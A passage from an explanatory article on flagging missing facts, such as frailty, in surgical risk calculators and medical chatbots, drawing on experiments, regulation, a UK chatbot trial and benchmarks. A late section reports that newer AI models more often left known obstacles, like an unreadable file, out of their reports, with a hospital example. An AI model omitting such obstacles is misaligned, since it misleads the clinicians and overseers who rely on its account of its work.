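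| Prompt before practice and with every house | $20,226 | −0.009 | −0.087 |

Only the 0.035 increase was statistically significant, and it was barely so. Telling less experienced people once that the model lacked some facts seems to have made their predictions worse. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the single prompt lowered people's trust in the model without showing them how to use it better, while the reminders prevented this by limiting their doubts to three specific facts. The group with reminders had the best average result, but chance could explain its advantage over the group without prompts.

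One experienced participant who had received a single prompt said the model's predictions did not help at all, "especially since they were missing information". Another, who had received the reminders, started from the prediction, "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the facts it lacked, and then moved the price up or down. The second participant's approach is also the right way to read the calculator's 4%.

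The experiment made it hard for the prompts to show a benefit, because participants could learn to use the missing facts without them. There were only eight facts, and immediate feedback during practice showed when the model was wrong. Across all three groups, 80% of participants mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. Surgeons have far more facts to consider and get much slower feedback, so a reminder may help them more. Flags are therefore worth testing in hospitals, though the experiment does not show that they would work there.

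The prompts also named the missing facts without indicating how much each one mattered. Heating type predicted prices well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for materials and finish. The model's other inputs already accounted for most of its effect, so a flag for such a factor could encourage people to count it twice. The researchers saw no sign of this, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, so participants had little reason to think it important. A flag for frailty should therefore state how much frailty adds beyond the tool's existing inputs, such as functional status.

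Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong got better results in more recent forecasting experiments, both when they showed people an algorithm's inputs and when they asked people to decide only how far to depart from its forecast. The tasks differed too much for a close comparison, but together the studies suggest that people benefit from being told that a gap exists and what to do about it. None of these experiments tested a flag that gave the direction and likely size of a missing factor's effect.

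### A flag for the 78-year-old

The American College of Surgeons' general disclaimer about its calculator gives the consultant no reason to treat the frail 78-year-old differently from a fit patient with the same percentage. It may also lead some readers to dismiss the calculator, as the single prompt apparently did with some house-price participants.

Experts, too, can be vague about gaps when they have no set format. *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment* examined how assessors of cancer drugs described uncertainty in their reports. Some named a deficiency, such as the lack of a randomised trial, some named its consequence, and others went straight to the remedy. The study's proposed structure began with three elements: the issue, its cause and the strategy for dealing with it. A flag on a risk estimate needs something similar, with more detail on size:

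| What to state | For the 78-year-old |
|---|---|
| The missing factor | Frailty, scored 5 on the Clinical Frailty Scale (CFS) before this illness |
| Direction | Raises the risk, because the 4% is an average over frail and fit patients |
| Likely size | Probably 7% to 10% |
| Effect on the decision | Takes the risk above the hospital's 5% threshold for critical care |
| Who can check it | The patient's daughter, or a geriatrician |

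In the notes, the trainee could shorten this to: "Calculator 4%, frailty not included. CFS 5 before this illness, so probably 7% to 10%, which is above our threshold for critical care. Daughter can confirm usual mobility." The consultant can challenge any part of that. For example, if the daughter says the patient was playing tennis last month, there is no longer a reason to raise the estimate.

The trainee should write a flag for a fit patient too, giving a risk of about 2% to 3%, so that the hospital's estimates stay right on average.

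The flag should give the new risk itself rather than a relative figure such as "frailty doubles the risk". Hart and colleagues warn that relative figures are more persuasive than absolute ones and easier to misread. A treatment that cuts the risk of death from 8% to 4% halves it, but prevents only 4 deaths among 100 patients. Hart and colleagues advise against giving both figures, because experiments suggest that the relative one sways people even when the absolute one is next to it. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit also recommends giving the chances of both success and failure. A surgeon who puts the risk at 8% could tell the patient that, of 100 people in a similar condition, about 8 would die within 30 days and 92 would survive.

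Clinicians would soon ignore the flags if there were too many, so the hospital should show one only when the missing factor could change a decision. If the calculator gives 1%, mild frailty will not raise the risk to 5%, but severe frailty might. The earlier calculation for a CFS score of 7 raised the risk from 4% to about 34%, and the same likelihood ratio would raise 1% to about 11%.

The house-price experiment suggests that the flag should appear beside each estimate, because a single warning during training did harm. However, the College does not allow hospitals to change its calculator's appearance or build it into their record systems, which may only open it in a new browser window. A hospital could instead put a frailty prompt beside the link and add a line for the flag to the form where staff record the result. The hospital should also record the calculator's version, because the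 flag would become wrong if the College added frailty to the inputs.

### What the law requires

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. The fourth is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

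To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the required inputs in plain language, describe the data behind the tool, and report how well it performed in clinical studies and which groups it has not been tested on. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected input values. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates when expected information is missing from the patient's record. The agency wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overload.

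The FDA's recommendations cover a blank field more clearly than a field the software never had. If nobody has entered the 78-year-old's kidney results, the software should flag that they are missing. The software has no field for frailty, and the closest FDA advice is that a tool's recommendations should use inputs that "do not omit material information". A developer could reasonably argue that frailty isn't material because other inputs cover part of its effect.

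The FDA does not think that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and are more likely to rely on it too much. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant to help with planning, provided the software meets the other criteria. But it still regulates software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A calculator that estimates 30-day mortality before emergency bowel surgery falls between these examples.

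Separate US rules cover certified health record software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the "source attributes" that developers had to provide for decision tools by the end of 2024. They include the tool's intended use, the uses it is not meant for, its training data, and whether it uses certain kinds of information, such as health assessments. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. A calculator that used functional status but not frailty could still truthfully declare that it used health assessments. The College's calculator may fall outside these rules, because they apply to tools supplied as part of certified software.

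These requirements may not last. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reported in January that they were still in force, but the federal office responsible for them has proposed to "fully remove" them, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Developers should check whether the change has become final. The office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The house-price experiment offers some support for this argument, since even reminders beside every prediction did not clearly improve accuracy. Few clinicians are likely to open a linked document during an emergency, either. But hospital staff can also use the documents to learn a tool's inputs, which someone there has to know before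 anyone can write a specific flag. Without a disclosure rule, the developer may not provide that information.

The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its input data and performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its output. A missing frailty field could count as a limitation, but neither article specifically requires providers to list relevant factors that the system lacks.

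When the Act became law in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals and developers should check which dates now apply to their systems.

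## When the tool is a chatbot

While waiting in the hospital corridor, the patient's daughter tells a chatbot that her mother is 78 and has a blocked bowel, and that the surgeon wants to operate tonight. She asks whether her mother should have the operation. She doesn't mention that her mother has needed help with shopping and housework for the past year, because she doesn't know that it matters.

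A calculator's form shows every user the same fields, while a chatbot starts with an empty text box. The chatbot works from whatever the user types, along with anything it has stored about the user or looks up. The daughter can reread her message, but she has no list of fields to show her what she left out.

The reply also looks more complete than a percentage. The chatbot might write several fluent paragraphs about blockages, surgical risks and recovery, based on three facts about her mother. A surgeon who sees "4%" may at least wonder what went into it.

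Silence is harder to interpret in a conversation than on a form. Suppose a quarter of patients like this one are frail, as in the worked example, and that 60% of families with a frail relative mention it (the 60% is invented). Of 1,000 families, 100 would then have a frail relative and not mention it, and 750 would have no frail relative. About 12% of the patients in these 850 families would be frail, and the average risk of death across all 850 would be 3.3% instead of 4%. A chatbot that slightly lowered its risk estimate when a family didn't mention frailty would be right on average, but its estimate would be further from the truth for this patient, whose risk is 8%. The right adjustment depends on how often people leave out important facts.

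### What people leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. It reports a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

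Each participant had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind the choice. Some used one of three large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another LLM played the patient.

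| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| LLM playing the patient, with help from the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with help from the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an LLM chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, but their odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high.

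The models working alone received the whole scenario, the equivalent of a completed form. People had the same text but had to decide which parts to pass on. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16 conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in answer to a question from the model. One person whose scenario described gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise rate, but the true share of incomplete opening messages is probably between a third and 70%.

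Missing information explains only part of the poor results. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, down from 95% when they had the full scenario, and some of that drop came from models misreading what people wrote. People then included a relevant condition in under 35% of their final answers. This second drop was larger, and it happened after a correct condition had appeared on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the models' suggestions. Better questions from a chatbot would mainly help with the first drop.

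Two of the conversations show how much can depend on one fact. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It advised the other user to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent answers to very similar messages, which is fair, since the shared symptoms were worrying enough by themselves. But a sudden onset is also a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, the condition in the scenario. The second user's scenario included the sudden onset, and GPT-4o could have asked about it.

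The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have taken less care than someone in real pain would. But someone in real pain has no written summary to copy from. The models are also two years old, and current ones are far more capable. More medical knowledge alone would not close the gap, though, because these models already did well when they had the facts. The researchers point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

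### Asking for the fact that matters most

A chatbot can ask questions too, which is its main advantage over a calculator with no field for frailty. It should start with the question whose answer is most likely to change its advice. A good first question for the daughter would be, "Before this illness, did your mother do her own shopping and housework?" This is better than "Is she frail?", because people may take "frail" to mean thin or old, and better than asking whether she needs help with dressing, because many mildly frail people dress themselves.

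The decision about critical care shows how much difference one question can make. With a threshold of 5%, a hospital treats one death on an ordinary ward as equal to 19 unnecessary nights in critical care. If nobody asks about frailty, all 2,500 patients in the worked example have an estimated risk of 4% and go to an ordinary ward, where 100 of them die. Those deaths are equivalent to 1,900 unnecessary nights. If someone asks, the 626 frail patients go to critical care, and the night is unnecessary for 576 of them. The other patients go to an ordinary ward, where 50 die, which is equivalent to another 950 nights, for a total of 1,526.

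The question therefore saves the equivalent of 374 nights, or 0.15 of a night per patient, and takes a few seconds to ask. A question about a fact too weak to move any estimate across the threshold would save nothing.

The daughter is asking about the operation itself, and there is no fixed threshold for that. The answer depends on what will happen to her mother without surgery and what her mother would be willing to live with afterwards. If the surgeon has already told the daughter that her mother will die without the operation, the most useful question for the chatbot to ask may be about her mother's wishes. The chatbot also has to consider which questions the daughter can answer. She knows whether her mother does her own shopping, but is unlikely to know her mother's kidney results.

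Each further question is usually less useful than the one before and gives the user another chance to give up. If one user in 20 leaves at every question, about 40% will have left after ten. Someone in a hospital corridor may have time for only one or two. A chatbot should never hold back urgent advice while it waits for a reply. The person with the terrible headache needed to hear "get emergency help now" before any questions about their medical history.

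*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement for the model, describes a similar policy. According to the company, the model fills in routine gaps from context and "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. A chatbot could likewise explain to the daughter what to ask the surgeon while it waits to hear about the shopping. OpenAI does not report in the announcement how often the model asks when it should.

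### Answering for more than one case

A chatbot can also answer for both possibilities. It might tell the daughter that if her mother was doing her own shopping and housework, her mother's risk is probably below average for patients like her. If her mother needed help with them, the risk is probably above average and she is more likely to lose independence, so the family should ask whether a geriatrician can see her and what life after the operation might be like.

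A conditional answer works best when the user may not reply, or when the answer will reach someone else who knows the missing fact. If the daughter forwards it to her brother, who does their mother's shopping, he can tell which half applies. Both of them also learn that frailty matters, which they might not learn from a question.

The condition in a conditional answer has to be something the user can observe. "If her physiological reserve is poor" would be accurate but useless to the daughter. A conditional answer still leaves the user to choose, and participants in the British trial were bad at choosing among the diagnoses that the models suggested. But they needed medical knowledge to judge which diagnosis fitted best. The daughter only has to remember who did the shopping.

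Conditional answers soon become unwieldy. One unknown yes-or-no fact gives two versions of the advice, and four can give 16. When several facts matter, the chatbot should ask about the most important one and use conditional answers only for facts the user can't determine.

### Naming what the answer leaves out

Sometimes nobody in the conversation can supply the missing fact, and the chatbot can't say much about how it would affect the answer, but it can still tell the user what is missing. To the daughter, it might write: "I don't know about your mother's memory or her scan results, so this doesn't take them into account. The surgeon can tell you whether either changes the plan."

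Like a flag on a calculator's estimate, the chatbot's caveat has to be short and specific. "I'm not a doctor, and individual circumstances vary" doesn't tell the daughter what to ask about.

If the chatbot doesn't know how frail the mother is, just saying so is its weakest response. That leaves the daughter to work out how frailty affects the answer, when the chatbot could have asked her one question and done it for her. Saying what is missing makes more sense when it is a scan result that the daughter hasn't seen. It is also better than nothing when the user has asked for a one-line answer, or when the reply will go straight into a document that other people will read.

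A user who doubts the answer can test it by adding a fact and asking again, much as the call screeners in Allegheny County did with their scores. But the two headache conversations suggest that small differences in wording can change a chatbot's advice, so one changed answer may have little to do with the added fact. The user should repeat both versions in fresh conversations before drawing a conclusion.

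### Measuring whether models ask

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI models on this skill and many others. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The doctors wrote separate marking criteria for each conversation, and an AI judge uses them to score a model's reply.

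One of the seven themes is context-seeking, which *Medmarks* (2026) defines as noticing when key information is missing and asking for the most informative context. The criteria for the daughter's message might give a chatbot points for asking how well her mother managed before the illness.

The best models in 2025 had doubled their average scores within a year, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they still did not seek context reliably. The worst case matters because the daughter will probably have only one conversation, and even a chatbot that asks about frailty in nine conversations out of ten may not ask in hers.

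The newest scores come from a related test, HealthBench Professional. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported these results, all from its own evaluations of the Claude models and its own:

| Model | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench values in GPT-6 Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model. Readers should therefore check the current figure before comparing models closely.

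These are overall scores, so they do not measure how often a model asks for missing information. If four of a conversation's 20 points are for asking about independence, a model that never asks but does everything else perfectly still scores 80%. A higher overall score could come from better questions or from better explanations of bowel surgery, and a family choosing a chatbot would want to know which. The scores are, however, adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, a model might gain points with a long reply that mentions every possible factor, and a tired reader would probably miss the one that matters.

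Any such test may also be a poor predictor of what happens with real users. *Medmarks* notes that most HealthBench conversations are synthetic. In the British trial, the LLM that played the patient got much better results than people did, and its results varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right course of action either every time or never. Its results in each scenario were only weakly related to people's results in choosing a course of action, and unrelated to their results in naming conditions. Unlike a simulated patient, which may answer any sensible question clearly, a worried daughter may misunderstand the question or answer a different one.

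HealthBench can therefore show whether a model tends to ask, but only a trial with real people can show whether asking helps them. Such a trial could randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks one question before answering, one that gives a conditional answer, or one that does neither, then compare their decisions. It should include scenarios where the opening message already contains everything important, because needless questions have drawbacks too.

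### Obstacles that a model leaves out of its report

In the cases discussed so far, the chatbot lacked a fact because nobody supplied it. AI models increasingly work as agents that open files, search records and write reports, and an agent can run into missing information during this work and fail to mention it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In two tests, though, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's summary, which calls these "known obstacles", so the models had already detected the problems they failed to report.

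Suppose a hospital asks an agent to summarise the 78-year-old's records before surgery. The agent can't open a letter from the geriatric clinic that rates her frailty, so it summarises the other records without mentioning the letter. A surgeon who sees nothing about frailty in the summary may conclude that the records contain no sign of it. This is worse than having no summary, because a surgeon who had searched the records would have seen that the letter wouldn't open.

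OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions in Codex. That is encouraging, because instructions are much easier to change than a model. A hospital could try this by requiring every summary to end with a list of the documents that the agent looked for but could not read. It would have to test the instruction on its own records, since OpenAI's result comes from a coding agent. An easy test is to remove a file and see whether the summary mentions that it is missing.

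### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers publish rules for their models' behavior, and these cover conversations like the daughter's more directly than the legal duties on medical software do. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence, and to share relevant information by default. It also treats needless caveats as a fault. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty where it matters, state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. It says that deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding is a form of lying.

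Calibration wouldn't help the daughter much, since a well-calibrated 4% can still be too low for a frail patient. The rule about sharing relevant information would help more, because a chatbot following it would tell her that frailty matters even though she didn't ask. But it can do so only if it recognises that frailty is relevant and that she hasn't mentioned it, and following every rule about honesty doesn't guarantee that it will.

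The Model Spec has also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, declining to answer the daughter is better than guessing wrongly about her mother. A good conditional answer is better still, because it is right whether or not her mother is frail.

The British trial tested models from 2024, so it does not show how well current models follow these rules. The GPT-6.2 results are more recent and show a clear shortfall, since a user would want to know that a file was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which suggests that the company treats such omissions as a matter of honesty as well as thoroughness. GPT-6 Astra's policy on questions fits the rules well, but theategory of evidence is the developer's description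 of its own product, and the overall HealthBench scores cannot confirm it.

Until there is better evidence, users should not assume that a chatbot will ask for missing information. The daughter can make this more likely by ending her message with "Before you answer, ask me the one or two things about my mother that would most change your advice." A doctor who uses a chatbot can ask it to list the facts it relied on and anything it looked for but could not find. Neither request guarantees a good answer, but either could prompt the chatbot to bring up frailty before anyone acts on its advice.
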